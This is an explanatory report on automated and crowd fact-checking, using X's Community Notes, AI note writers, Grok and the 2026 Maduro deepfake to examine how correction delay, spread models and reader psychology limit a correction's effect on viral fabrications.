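# Why fast automated fact-checks may fail to stop viral fabrications

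## How a false post spreads and how it can be corrected

Automated fact-checking uses software to find doubtful claims, search for evidence about them and draft corrections. Since 2025 it has moved from research prototypes onto social media, above all X (formerly Twitter). AI programs now write about half of the corrections that appear under posts on X, and a chatbot answers users who ask whether a post is true. Automation is attractive because a program can produce a sourced draft in minutes, while professional fact-checkers work more slowly and a fabrication can reach millions of people within days. But a draft has no effect until people see it, and the platform keeps showing the post in the meantime.

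### One video, from posting to correction

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The same day, the X account Wall Street Apes, which has over a million followers, posted an AI-generated clip of people weeping among Venezuelan flags and thanking Donald Trump for their freedom. The earliest copy that the American fact-checker PolitiFact could find went up on TikTok that day, on an account that had posted other AI-generated videos. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted the clip late in the evening, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Falls for Fake Video of Venezuelans Celebrating Trump*. Other users shared it on Instagram, Threads and Facebook.

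Little reliable news competed with it. In *Fake AI-generated videos shared by Musk about Venezuela received millions of views*, Gooch quotes Benjamin Dubow of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who said there was "almost no news coming out" in the first hours after the capture. Gooch also describes a second fabrication, a photo of Maduro under arrest. An X user with fewer than 100 followers made it with a Google image generator and posted it within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement.

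Journalists used ordinary investigative methods to check the video. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify traced it to the TikTok account. AFP's fact-checkers ran a reverse image search and found a flag that mixed American stars with Venezuelan stripes (*Musk reshares AI-generated Venezuelan celebration clip after US military operation*, 2026). PolitiFact noticed a girl who vanishes from the background. By the time PolitiFact published, the post on X had 5.3 million views.

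X users also attached a Community Note, a short correction that other users had rated as helpful. It began, "This video is AI generated". CNBC's *AI-generated content spreads after Maduro’s removal* (2026) reported over 5.6 million views and at least 38,000 reshares, and said that Musk had since removed his repost. The clip later disappeared from TikTok but stayed on X. CNBC did not say when the note appeared, so we can't tell how many of those views came before the correction.

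### Belief, sharing and reach

The Venezuelan clip is a fabrication, meaning an invented claim, image, audio clip or video that someone presents as real, whether or not AI made it. The definition includes items made without AI because most false content still has other origins. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) found that AI-generated material made up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checked.

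A correction can affect whether people believe a claim, whether they share it, and how many people the platform shows it to, which is its reach. For the Venezuelan clip, the 38,000 reshares measure sharing and the 5.6 million views roughly measure reach, since one person can account for several views, but nobody measured belief. These outcomes can change independently. Some people share clips they doubt because the message suits them, while others believe a clip and never share it. A platform can also keep showing a post to new people after everyone who read the correction has stopped believing it.

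How far a post spreads depends heavily on how the platform orders its feed. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the platform's software collects a set of candidates and estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each one. In engagement-based ranking, the software combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The estimates come from models that use past behavior and current reactions to the post. A clip that provokes strong early reactions scores well, so more people see it, and their reactions go into the next round of estimates. The score doesn't reflect whether a post is true unless the platform adds a measure of that. Even a reply asking whether a video is real can raise the video's score.

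### From a fast draft to a smaller audience

Suppose an AI system drafts a fact-check ten minutes after a fabrication appears. Five conditions must then be met, one after another, before the draft reduces the fabrication's reach and how much people believe and share it.

The check has to be right, and having the evidence available does not guarantee that. When Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fakes in circulation, multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its own checks.

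The publication delay is the time between a post's appearance and the moment ordinary users can see a correction. Drafting takes up only part of it. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) cites research finding that a note on X has taken 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Many false posts never receive a visible correction. The share that do is called coverage. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published about 900 notes in the first six months of its American program. Over a similar period, it put fact-check warnings on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The comparison is rough, because the markets differ and one professional check can lead to warnings on many copies of a claim, but the gap is very large.

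To work, a correction must reach the people who saw the post. Someone who scrolled past the Venezuelan clip on Saturday night had no particular reason to return to it on Monday. A note under one post on X also does not correct copies elsewhere. The German broadcaster DW checked a similar AI-made clip of celebrating Venezuelans that had over 4.5 million views on Instagram alone.

A correction works only if seeing it changes what people believe or share. Meta's data, which European fact-checkers cited in their response to the Oversight Board, show that 95% of users do not click through to a post once it carries a fact-check warning. That is a large change in behavior, but people who don't click may still believe the claim. Even after people accept a correction, the false information can keep influencing their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

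Last, the feed has to show the post to fewer people. This can happen indirectly, if people who read the correction stop liking and reposting the post and its score falls. The platform can also demote a post or account, which means deliberately lowering its position in feeds. PolitiFact explains that under its professional fact-checking program, Meta reduced the distribution of posts that checkers had found false and notified people who had shared them. But Meta confirmed to its Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews its content decisions, that a Community Note does not affect a post's distribution, Jahangir reports.

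Speed mainly affects the second and third conditions, visibility and exposure, where a faster note has a large advantage. Suppose a note appears when a post already has 80% of the views it would get without one, and the note halves all growth from then on. The after-note effect, the cut in further growth, is 50%, but the lifetime effect, the cut in the post's total views, is only 10%. If the same note had appeared when the post had 20% of those views, and had worked equally well, the lifetime effect would have been 40%.

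### Four forms of correction

Professional fact-checks come from news agencies and specialist organizations such as AFP, PolitiFact and Full Fact. Their staff choose a claim, do original reporting and publish a verdict with the evidence. Readers normally see the result as an article, or as a label if the platform has an agreement with the checkers.

On X, volunteers propose crowd notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. A bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree, determines whether a note is published under the post for everyone to see. X says the notes are independent of the company's own viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. Meta and TikTok have built similar systems.

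An AI note writer is a program that submits notes to the same raters. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung describes how an early one he built works. Users request a note on a post, and X passes posts with enough requests to the program. A search model gathers articles, and a language model drafts a short note with a link. The program then opens the link to check that the page supports the note, because language models often invent web addresses. Other filters discard drafts that respond to a joke, mostly agree with the post, or claim that something did not happen. The builder found this last problem hard to fix, as the program tended to deny events after only a small search. The remaining notes go to X, where people vote on them.

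*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own program, which predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, drafts several candidate notes, and deletes its own submissions when early ratings look poor. It finds posts through formal requests and through signals in ordinary conversation, such as replies asking "@grok is this true?" Human raters still decide whether a note is published, so a faster program shortens the wait for a draft but not the wait for ratings.

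Asking Grok, X's built-in chatbot, that same question also produces the fourth form of correction, a chatbot reply on request. Grok answers publicly in the thread, and no person rates the answer first, which makes this the fastest of the four forms and the least supervised. The answer is easy to miss because it sits among other replies instead of directly under the post. People still use Grok heavily. It published some 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15, 2025, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation. About 130,000 of those posts concerned the war, and nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab found that Grok gave different users conflicting answers about one fake video, and that its answers improved once a Community Note, a slower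 form of correction, appeared for it to cite.

### From Birdwatch to AI writers

Twitter introduced its crowd notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot in the United States. For almost two years the notes appeared only on a separate site, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute. Musk bought the company in 2022 and laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In November of that year the company renamed the program Community Notes and began placing well-rated notes directly under posts. Users in other countries gained access over the next two years.

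In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and adopt crowd-written notes, while keeping professional fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. In March, X made Grok free to all its users. In July, X opened Community Notes to automated writers, and it admitted the first one on September 2.

The programs took over a large part of the work within a year. At first, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November one bot had written 1,143 notes since September 1, more than any other contributor. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Miller and colleagues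 put the share from X's own program alone at 52% for June. They work for SpaceXAI, on the team that runs Community Notes, but Indicator had found nearly the same proportion in the public data a month earlier.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on readers are the best evidence about belief. Researchers randomly assign people to see a false post with or without a correction, then ask what they think and whether they would share it. But the researchers put the correction in front of participants, and it is easier to say in a survey that one would share a post than to share it. Researchers test machine-written checks by comparing them with expert verdicts or asking readers to judge them. These tests help show whether a check is right and persuasive, but not whether anyone on a platform would come across it.

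X releases its Community Notes records in full, and they can be used to measure publication delay. R Street Institute had 423,915 notes and 35.5 million ratings from seven months to work with. The records include the author type, the ratings and the time of the first verdict. They are less useful for judging the quality of notes, because most notes never collect enough ratings for a verdict, and an unpublished note may be poor or may just have had too few raters. They are even less useful for measuring coverage, because they leave out false posts on which nobody proposed a note.

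Measurements on X track a post's views and reposts before and after its note appears, so they give direct evidence of sharing and reach but not of belief. Nearly every post spreads more slowly as it ages, so researchers need similar posts without notes to measure how much of the slowdown the note caused. Case reports, like those on the Venezuelan clip, show the order of events and where a correction failed. But journalists pick cases because they were spectacular, and the timings can be approximate. X does not record exactly when a note begins to appear under a post, so DFRLab had to date one from the earliest screenshot that showed it.

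Feed experiments reorder posts for some users and compare what those users then see, usually without any correction. Trials and natural experiments test measures that platforms have tried, such as demotion or friction (a step or limit that makes sharing slower or harder). They can measure real reach on a large scale, but the platforms largely choose what to test and what to release. When a rule changes for everyone at once, it is also hard to separate its effect from whatever else happened that week.

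None of these methods lets researchers release the same fabrication twice, correcting it after ten minutes in one run and after ten hours in the other. Simulations of spread do, but their results depend on what the modeler assumes about how posts travel and how people respond to a correction.

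## Models of spread: how much a faster correction could achieve

The benefit of a faster note depends on how much notes slow a post's spread and how much of that spread is still to come when the note appears.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a post has V views when its note appears and would gain another G without one. If the note cuts that growth by a fraction a, the post ends up with V + (1 − a)G views instead of V + G. The saving is aG. Dividing it by the total the post would otherwise have reached gives:

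lifetime effect = a × G / (V + G) = after-note effect × share of the total still to come

The formula is true by definition for both views and reposts. Dividing the percentage cut in the total by the percentage cut in further views or reposts gives the share that was still to come. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated both cuts for notes on X in spring 2023. The notes cut further views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, so about 41% of the views were still to come when the notes appeared. For reposts the cuts were 46.1% and 11.6%, so only about 25% were still to come. People evidently keep seeing a post after most of the reposting is over.

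With no delay, all of a post's reposts and views would come after the note, so the note's effect on the totals would equal its effect after it appears. The post would lose 46% of its reposts but only 13.5% of its views. Eliminating the delay would roughly quadruple notes' effect on total reposts and more than double their effect on total views.

This is an extrapolation, because even the fastest quarter of the notes took between 1 and 12 hours. It assumes that a note works as well on a brand-new post as on one many hours old. The repost results, sorted by note speed, give some idea of how safe that assumption is. The last column is the total cut divided by the cut in further reposts.

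| Note appeared after | Cut in further reposts | Cut in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Over the first two days, a note's effect on later spread falls by only about a fifth, while the share of spread still to come falls by more than three quarters. Late notes fail mainly because little spread is left to prevent. This is only an association, since posts that attract quick notes may differ from others, for example by being more obviously fake.

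Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, more directly tested the effect of earlier display. They estimated from 36 hours of repost data per post that notes had cut total reposts by 14.9%. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after its post, the reduction rose to 52.3%. It shrank with longer simulated delays and was no longer statistically significant after 24 hours. The two-hour estimate has little data behind it, because the earliest note took about 75 minutes to appear and only 5.2% appeared within four hours. Still, it is close to the 46% from the simple formula. The study counted only reposts, so it does not test the much smaller figure for views.

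### How quickly attention fades

On X, the share of a post's views still to come shrinks within hours. In January 2023, just after Twitter opened its view counts to researchers, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after a day. The median half-life, the time a tweet took to collect half of its first-day views, was 79.5 minutes, and the mean was 131.6. In a larger sample, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting. The typical tweet's view count still grew by a factor of 3.75 between the first 20 minutes and the end of the day. Nearly three quarters of the day's views were therefore still to come at 20 minutes, so a quick draft would have been in time for most of the audience.

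But few of those tweets resembled a viral fabrication. After half an hour the median tweet had seven views, and only about 0.5% had more than 1,000. Pfeffer and colleagues also left aside tweets that take off days or months later. Posts that end up with notes seem to keep spreading for longer. In Chuai and colleagues' data, they took 6.25 hours on average to reach half of their 36-hour reposts. That leaves more time for a correction than the tweet study suggests, but the median note took 18.1 hours.

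Attention lasts longer on some other platforms than on X. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) tracked 48,406 news videos from 75 countries and found that half of the first day's views arrived within about seven hours on average, with national averages between 4 and 15 hours. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok videos that spread alarm about ordinary foods with other food videos. One day after upload, 45% of the comments on the alarming videos had arrived, compared with 51% for the others. Comments are a poor proxy for views, and few of the alarming videos were outright false. But if views last about as long as comments, a correction that took half a day would miss less of the audience on TikTok than on X.

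Removals also show how much of a post's engagement is still to come when a platform acts. Removal stops all further engagement, so it reduces the post's lifetime total by that share. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that the share on Facebook was only 21.2% of predicted engagement, at a median delay of 21 hours.

### When a small cut in sharing matters

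The formula takes the after-note effect as given, but sharing compounds. Someone who decides not to repost also doesn't show the post to followers who might have reposted it. Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a branching model. Applied to sharing, its central quantity, R, is the average number of new sharers each sharer produces. One poster leads to R sharers, who lead to R² more. When R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

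If each sharer leads an average of 0.9 other people to share a post (R = 0.9), a cascade averages 10 sharers, counting the original poster. In X's own test of notes, people were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a post that had one. If notes cut sharing by 30%, R falls to 0.63 and the average cascade shrinks to about 2.7 sharers, a drop of 73%. The same cut has much less effect on a post that spreads less readily. With R = 0.4, the average falls from 1.67 sharers to 1.39, a drop of 17%.

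With R = 2.5, the cut leaves R at 1.75, so the post still spreads, but more slowly. The tenth round of sharing brings in about 270 people instead of 9,500. In the standard epidemic model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a post with R = 2.5 eventually reaches 89% of the population, and one with R = 1.75 reaches 71%. Stopping the growth would take a cut of at least 60%. The same change in behavior can therefore nearly eliminate one cascade but leave another with most of its eventual reach, depending on how close R is to 1.

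Measured values of R tend to be below 1. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, fitted a branching model to tweets from the second half of 2022 and found a median of 0.75 for the hashtag #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst. They point out that the long-run value has to be below 1 because every cascade eventually dies out. But a long-run average below 1 can include an early burst in which R is well above 1 because most of the likely sharers have not yet seen the post.

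Speed could matter most during that burst. Suppose a post has R = 2 for six rounds of sharing and R = 0.5 afterwards. Without a correction, 191 people share it. A 30% cut in sharing that begins after the sixth round reduces the total to about 161, or 15% fewer. If the same cut applies from the start, the total is about 28, or 85% fewer. Both corrections are equally persuasive to each reader, but the early one prevents more sharing because the people it stops would have recruited others during the growth phase.

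If real posts behaved like this, the zero-delay figure of 46% for reposts would be much too low. The records from X give only modest support for this. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut further reposts by 49.6%, against 44.1% for those that took 12 to 23 hours. Chuai and colleagues found that the cut deepened from 36.3% in the first hour after display to 67.4% in the twelfth, as one would expect if people who were deterred from reposting also didn't lead others to repost. Part of that rise may be due to a display delay, because until October 2023 X took about an hour to show a note after the rating system had approved it.

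Cascades on X are also flatter than the example. Slaughter and colleagues rebuilt the chains of reposts and estimated that without notes the average post would have had 2,234 reposts, with about 1,570 in the widest layer of the chain. That layer is usually the first, the people who reposted the original directly. (The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because they could rebuild the chains for only some of the posts.) When most sharers come straight from the original post, stopping one of them prevents few other reposts. The effect of a note in the first hour is still unknown, because hardly any have appeared that early.

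Schneider and Rizoiu also use the branching model to study delay. They assume that a platform removes a harmful post after a set time, and let R′ stand for the number of new posts it has directly triggered by then. Removal prevents a share of all later harmful posts equal to (R − R′)/(1 − R′). If removal comes when a post has triggered half of its direct responses, it prevents 82% of the later posts when R = 0.9 but only 25% when R = 0.4. Removal therefore prevents a larger share of later posts when the content is more viral. For removal after 24 hours, they calculated a reduction of 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst. Half of the direct responses came within 7 and 14 minutes respectively, but removal after a day still helps because some people respond even later. The calculation is generous in one respect, because it assumes that the platform finds every harmful post that the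 first one triggers and removes each of them after the same delay, whereas a note corrects only one post.

### People the feed reaches without a sharer

In the simple branching model, people see a post only if someone they follow posted or shared it. Actual feeds also recommend posts to people beyond those followers, so a cut in sharing affects reach differently than it would in the model.

Suppose each of the 10 sharers in the earlier cascade with R = 0.9 shows the post to 100 people, for 1,000 views, and the feed recommends it to another 2,000 people, none of whom share it. If a correction cuts sharing by 30%, the cascade shrinks to 2.7 sharers and 270 views. The number of sharers still falls by 73%, but if the feed keeps recommending the post as before, total views fall by only 24%, from 3,000 to 2,270.

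More generally, if a fraction p of later views comes through reposts and nothing else changes, cutting reposts by some percentage cuts views by p times that percentage. The X averages, 46.1% for reposts and 13.5% for views, would fit a p of about 29%, though this is an illustration, not a measurement. Views may have fallen less than reposts for several reasons. An author with a million followers reaches most of them without any reposts, and the reposts that a note prevents may come mainly from accounts with small audiences. Some people may also look at a post because it has a note. The repost chains can't separate these explanations, because Slaughter and colleagues linked a repost directly to the original whenever none of the accounts the reposter followed had shared it earlier. The first layer of each chain therefore mixes the author's own followers with people who found the post through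 a recommendation or a search.

Chuai and colleagues observe that X's published ranking code contains no penalty for a post with a note, so a note can reduce the feed's recommendations of a post only by changing what users do. Fewer likes and reposts can lower the post's score, which leads the feed to recommend it less, but an argument over the note can raise the score again.

Recommendations can also restart a cascade. Some of the people who are recommended the post will share it, and each of them starts a new chain. When R is below 1, each chain eventually ends, but the post can keep gaining sharers as long as recommendations keep starting new ones.

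### Simulating faster action

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues based their simulation in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022) on Twitter posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. They identified 454 viral events, with more than 10 million posts in all. The model calculates the expected number of posts in each five-minute step as exp(α + βv), where α is a baseline, v is the story's current "virality" and β is the strength of virality's effect. Virality decays over time, and each new post adds to it according to how many followers the poster has. The researchers fitted the model to each event separately, then simulated all 454 events 500 times with and without various measures to reduce spread.

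Removing every post about a story after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, and removing them after four hours cut it by 55.6%. Removal stops all further growth, so these figures are again the share of posts still to come. A note that cut further posts by 46%, the average reduction in reposts on X, would cut the total by about 43% if it appeared after half an hour and 26% after four hours. The share of stories acted on matters just as much. If a platform removed only one story in five, and those stories were of average size, removal after 30 minutes would cut the total by only about 19%.

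Milder measures did surprisingly well. A "circuit breaker" that lowered virality by 10% after four hours reduced posts by 45.3%, nearly as much as removal at the same moment. But virality (v) is part of an exponent in the model, so a small change in it has a large effect. If α is zero and βv is 7, the model produces about 1,100 posts in five minutes. Lowering v by 10% reduces the exponent to 6.3 and the number of posts to about 545 in the same five minutes. The result therefore doesn't show that a feed could get the same benefit by cutting a post's views by 10%.

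The simulated nudges, which made people less likely to share from the start, are closer to an instant correction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled them by shrinking every poster's following. A 10% nudge cut posts by 26.4%, a 20% nudge by 40.3% and a 40% nudge by 55.6%. The effect of notes in X's own test falls between the 20% and 40% nudges, so an instant note on every post would cut total posts by between 40% and 56%. The zero-delay extrapolation for reposts, 46%, falls inside that range, so two quite different methods put the maximum reduction in sharing at around half.

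The researchers also combined weak versions of the measures: a 10% nudge, circuit breakers on 5% of content after two hours, removal of a fifth of that content after four hours, and bans for large or verified accounts that repeatedly spread false stories. Together these cut posts by 53.3%, even though most stories never triggered a circuit breaker.

These numbers depend on several modeling choices. The model assumes that a single exposure is enough for someone to pass a story on, which is reasonable for reposting but not for belief, since belief often takes more than one exposure. It has no follower network because the researchers could not know whom Twitter's algorithm was showing each post to. They dropped 90 of the 544 events they had first identified, including those about Dominion voting machines, and they say the model would probably fail for stories with heavy news coverage. Fabrications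 about wars or disasters often spread amid such coverage. The researchers also capped the number of posts in each interval at twice the number observed, to stop rare runs from growing out of control. The cap applied in fewer than 1% of runs and, if anything, makes the measures look slightly less effective.

Validation is a bigger problem. Without any intervention, the model produced about 10.8 million posts, close to the 10.4 million observed. However, each run lasted as long as the real event and drew its follower counts from the accounts that had posted at that moment, which made a close match easier to get. Using those follower counts also means that a simulated intervention can reduce how many people post but can't change which kinds of accounts join later, whereas a real correction at 30 minutes might keep a celebrity from joining at hour three. No platform has tested the measures in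 an experiment that could settle this. The simulation also counts posts, including replies and quotes that may have been critical, so we can learn little from it about reach.

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated how far messages spread through a network of 10,006 accounts and 1.8 million follower links, built from Twitter data. Each account had a feed of messages from the accounts it followed. At each step, an account could post something new or reshare a message from its feed, and appealing, recent and popular messages were more likely to be reshared. About 1% of messages were illegal. The simulated platform removed these at random, at a rate set to produce a chosen average delay, and a removed message disappeared from every feed. The researchers averaged 70 runs for each setting and compared them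 with 70 runs without removal.

When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95–100% on every measure. With an average delay of one day, it cut reach and total views by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days the benefit was negligible. Truong and colleagues estimated from platforms' reports to the European Union that actual average delays ranged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube.

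These results are far more favorable to slow action than those of Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whose simulated platform had lost nearly half of the possible benefit after four hours. Part of the difference arises because the removal times are averages. When messages are removed at random after an average of nine hours, one in ten is gone within the first hour and half are gone in a little over six. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted their model to stories that had already gone viral, while Truong and colleagues assumed that illegal messages are no more appealing than others. They acknowledge that their model may understate the harm from delay if such messages are more engaging. Both simulations show a steep loss within the first day or so, but the exact timing depends on the model.

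Truong and colleagues also left out the second channel, recommendations from outside a user's network. This may matter little for simulating removal, because a platform can't recommend a deleted post, though recommendations do add views before the deletion. But a platform can keep recommending a corrected post, so a simulation of faster notes built on the same design would tend to overstate how much they reduce reach.

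## Experiments on readers: what a correction changes and what remains

The models of spread assume that people behave differently after seeing a correction. In most experiments on readers, fact-checks reduce belief in the claims they correct.

### How much corrections reduce false belief

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Exposure to the misinformation had raised false belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks must have also corrected false beliefs people already held. A late correction can therefore still make beliefs more accurate if people see it, although it can't undo earlier views or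 reposts of the fabrication.

In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) tested corrections of vaccine claims on 10,600 people and found smaller gains. Accuracy rose by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 15% of the range in the four-country study. The people who were initially most skeptical of vaccines changed least. The researchers found no increase in willingness to get vaccinated, though their study was too small to rule out a modest one. Unlike people scrolling through a feed, participants could not skip straight past the videos.

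Labels attached to posts are closer to what platforms use. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. Participants saw a mix of true and false headlines, and one group saw warning labels on most of the false ones. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and in eleven, they said whether they would share them. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

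Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, warning labels reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) offers several possible reasons why labels work on people who say they distrust them. One is that someone may doubt the fact-checker but still not want to be seen sharing a post with a warning. That would also explain why the labels reduced sharing more than belief, although the difference may be due to chance.

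These percentages apply only to people who see the label, so delay reduces the label's overall effect on belief, just as it reduces a note's effect on views. If 80% of a post's eventual audience sees it before the label appears and doesn't return, a 27.6% reduction in belief among the rest lowers average belief across the whole audience by only 5.5%.

A fact-check on a separate website reaches far fewer of the people who read a false claim than a label does. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, cites data on Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election. Of the people who read an article from an untrustworthy site that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. Even if the fact-check had reduced belief among those people as much as a label does, average belief among all the article's readers would have fallen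 by less than 1%.

### The backfire effect

Many journalists and researchers once feared that corrections would strengthen false beliefs, largely because of five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with students in 2005 and 2006. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, and some versions also corrected it. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it. In 2005, for example, this happened when conservatives read a correction of the claim that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But *Processing political misinformation* recounts that in 2006 a correction on the same subject made conservatives' beliefs more accurate.

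Nyhan describes how news coverage turned this mixed result into a general rule that facts don't change minds. Later experiments gave the rule little support. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that backfired. According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Martel and Rand saw no sign of backfire either, even in the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least.

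Some of the early backfire results may have come from poor measurement. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce a backfire effect with vaccine myths. The replication used several questions for each outcome because answers to a single question are often unreliable, and in a small group, random error in those answers can look like backfire.

A related fear was that people would remember the false claim repeated in a correction but forget the correction itself. Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* by showing some participants a fact-check of a claim they had not seen in the experiment. A week later, those participants believed the claim no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. A large increase in automated corrections is therefore unlikely to strengthen false beliefs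 just by repeating them.

### Why the false version keeps its influence

In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the standard demonstration of the continued influence effect, in which false information continues to influence people after it has been corrected. Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report suggested that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some participants later read that no such materials had been there. The researchers then asked indirect questions, such as what could have caused the explosions.

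Many participants who had read the correction still mentioned the paint and gas. Later experiments with the same method usually include one group that never sees the false cause and one that sees it without a correction. People who read the correction tend to fall between these two groups, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*. Forgetting doesn't fully explain this. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

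*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out psychologists' two main explanations. On the retrieval account, people store both the false claim and the correction, and the two compete in memory. A question about explosions readily brings the gas cylinders to mind but may not bring back the correction. On the mental-model account, people build a causal story of the event. The correction removes the cause of the fire from that story, and people keep using the false cause because nothing else fills the gap.

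Both processes may be at work, but the mental-model account leads more directly to a remedy, which is to supply another cause. When Johnson and Seifert's reports included evidence of arson, participants relied less on the paint and gas. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of the research, recommends that corrections explain what happened as well as refute the false claim. That is hard within minutes of a breaking story, because a checker can often establish that a video is synthetic before anyone knows what happened at the scene.

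Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, agree that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction but disagree about how much. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that corrections had large effects, but that the misinformation still had a substantial influence afterward, of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05. The two teams used different sets of studies, so the size of the effect probably depends heavily on the materials and questions.

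Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when time had passed between the misinformation and the correction. This gives speed some value beyond reaching more people. But the studies they compared also differed in other ways, so the delay may not be the cause.

### Warnings that come before the video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a warning that people read before the video began, which is sooner than any fact-check could reach them. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses.

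In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video that looked as if it had been secretly filmed in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers filmed one actor and used face-swapping software to replace his face with another actor's. In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses that someone saw her eating a burger. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short explanation of what a deepfake is.

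Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes") and explained their answers. The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. In the first two experiments, a control group watched the real footage of the bar scene with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. The second experiment also included a general warning that deepfakes exist, without saying that this video was one. The table shows the percentage of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

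| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession hidden by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |
| Deepfake without a warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake after a general warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake after a specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Deepfake after a warning, counting only people who thought it was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

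The specific warning helped a good deal. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one, compared with −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence and left 37%. But the last row of the table shows that convincing people the video was fake did not remove the rest. About half of those who said it was a deepfake still used it as evidence of guilt. (For the second experiment, this row combines people who had seen either warning.)

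Many participants seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning concluded that the video was fake. Only 42% of them cited the warning as a reason, while 62% cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw. As fakes improve, people will find fewer flaws that confirm a warning.

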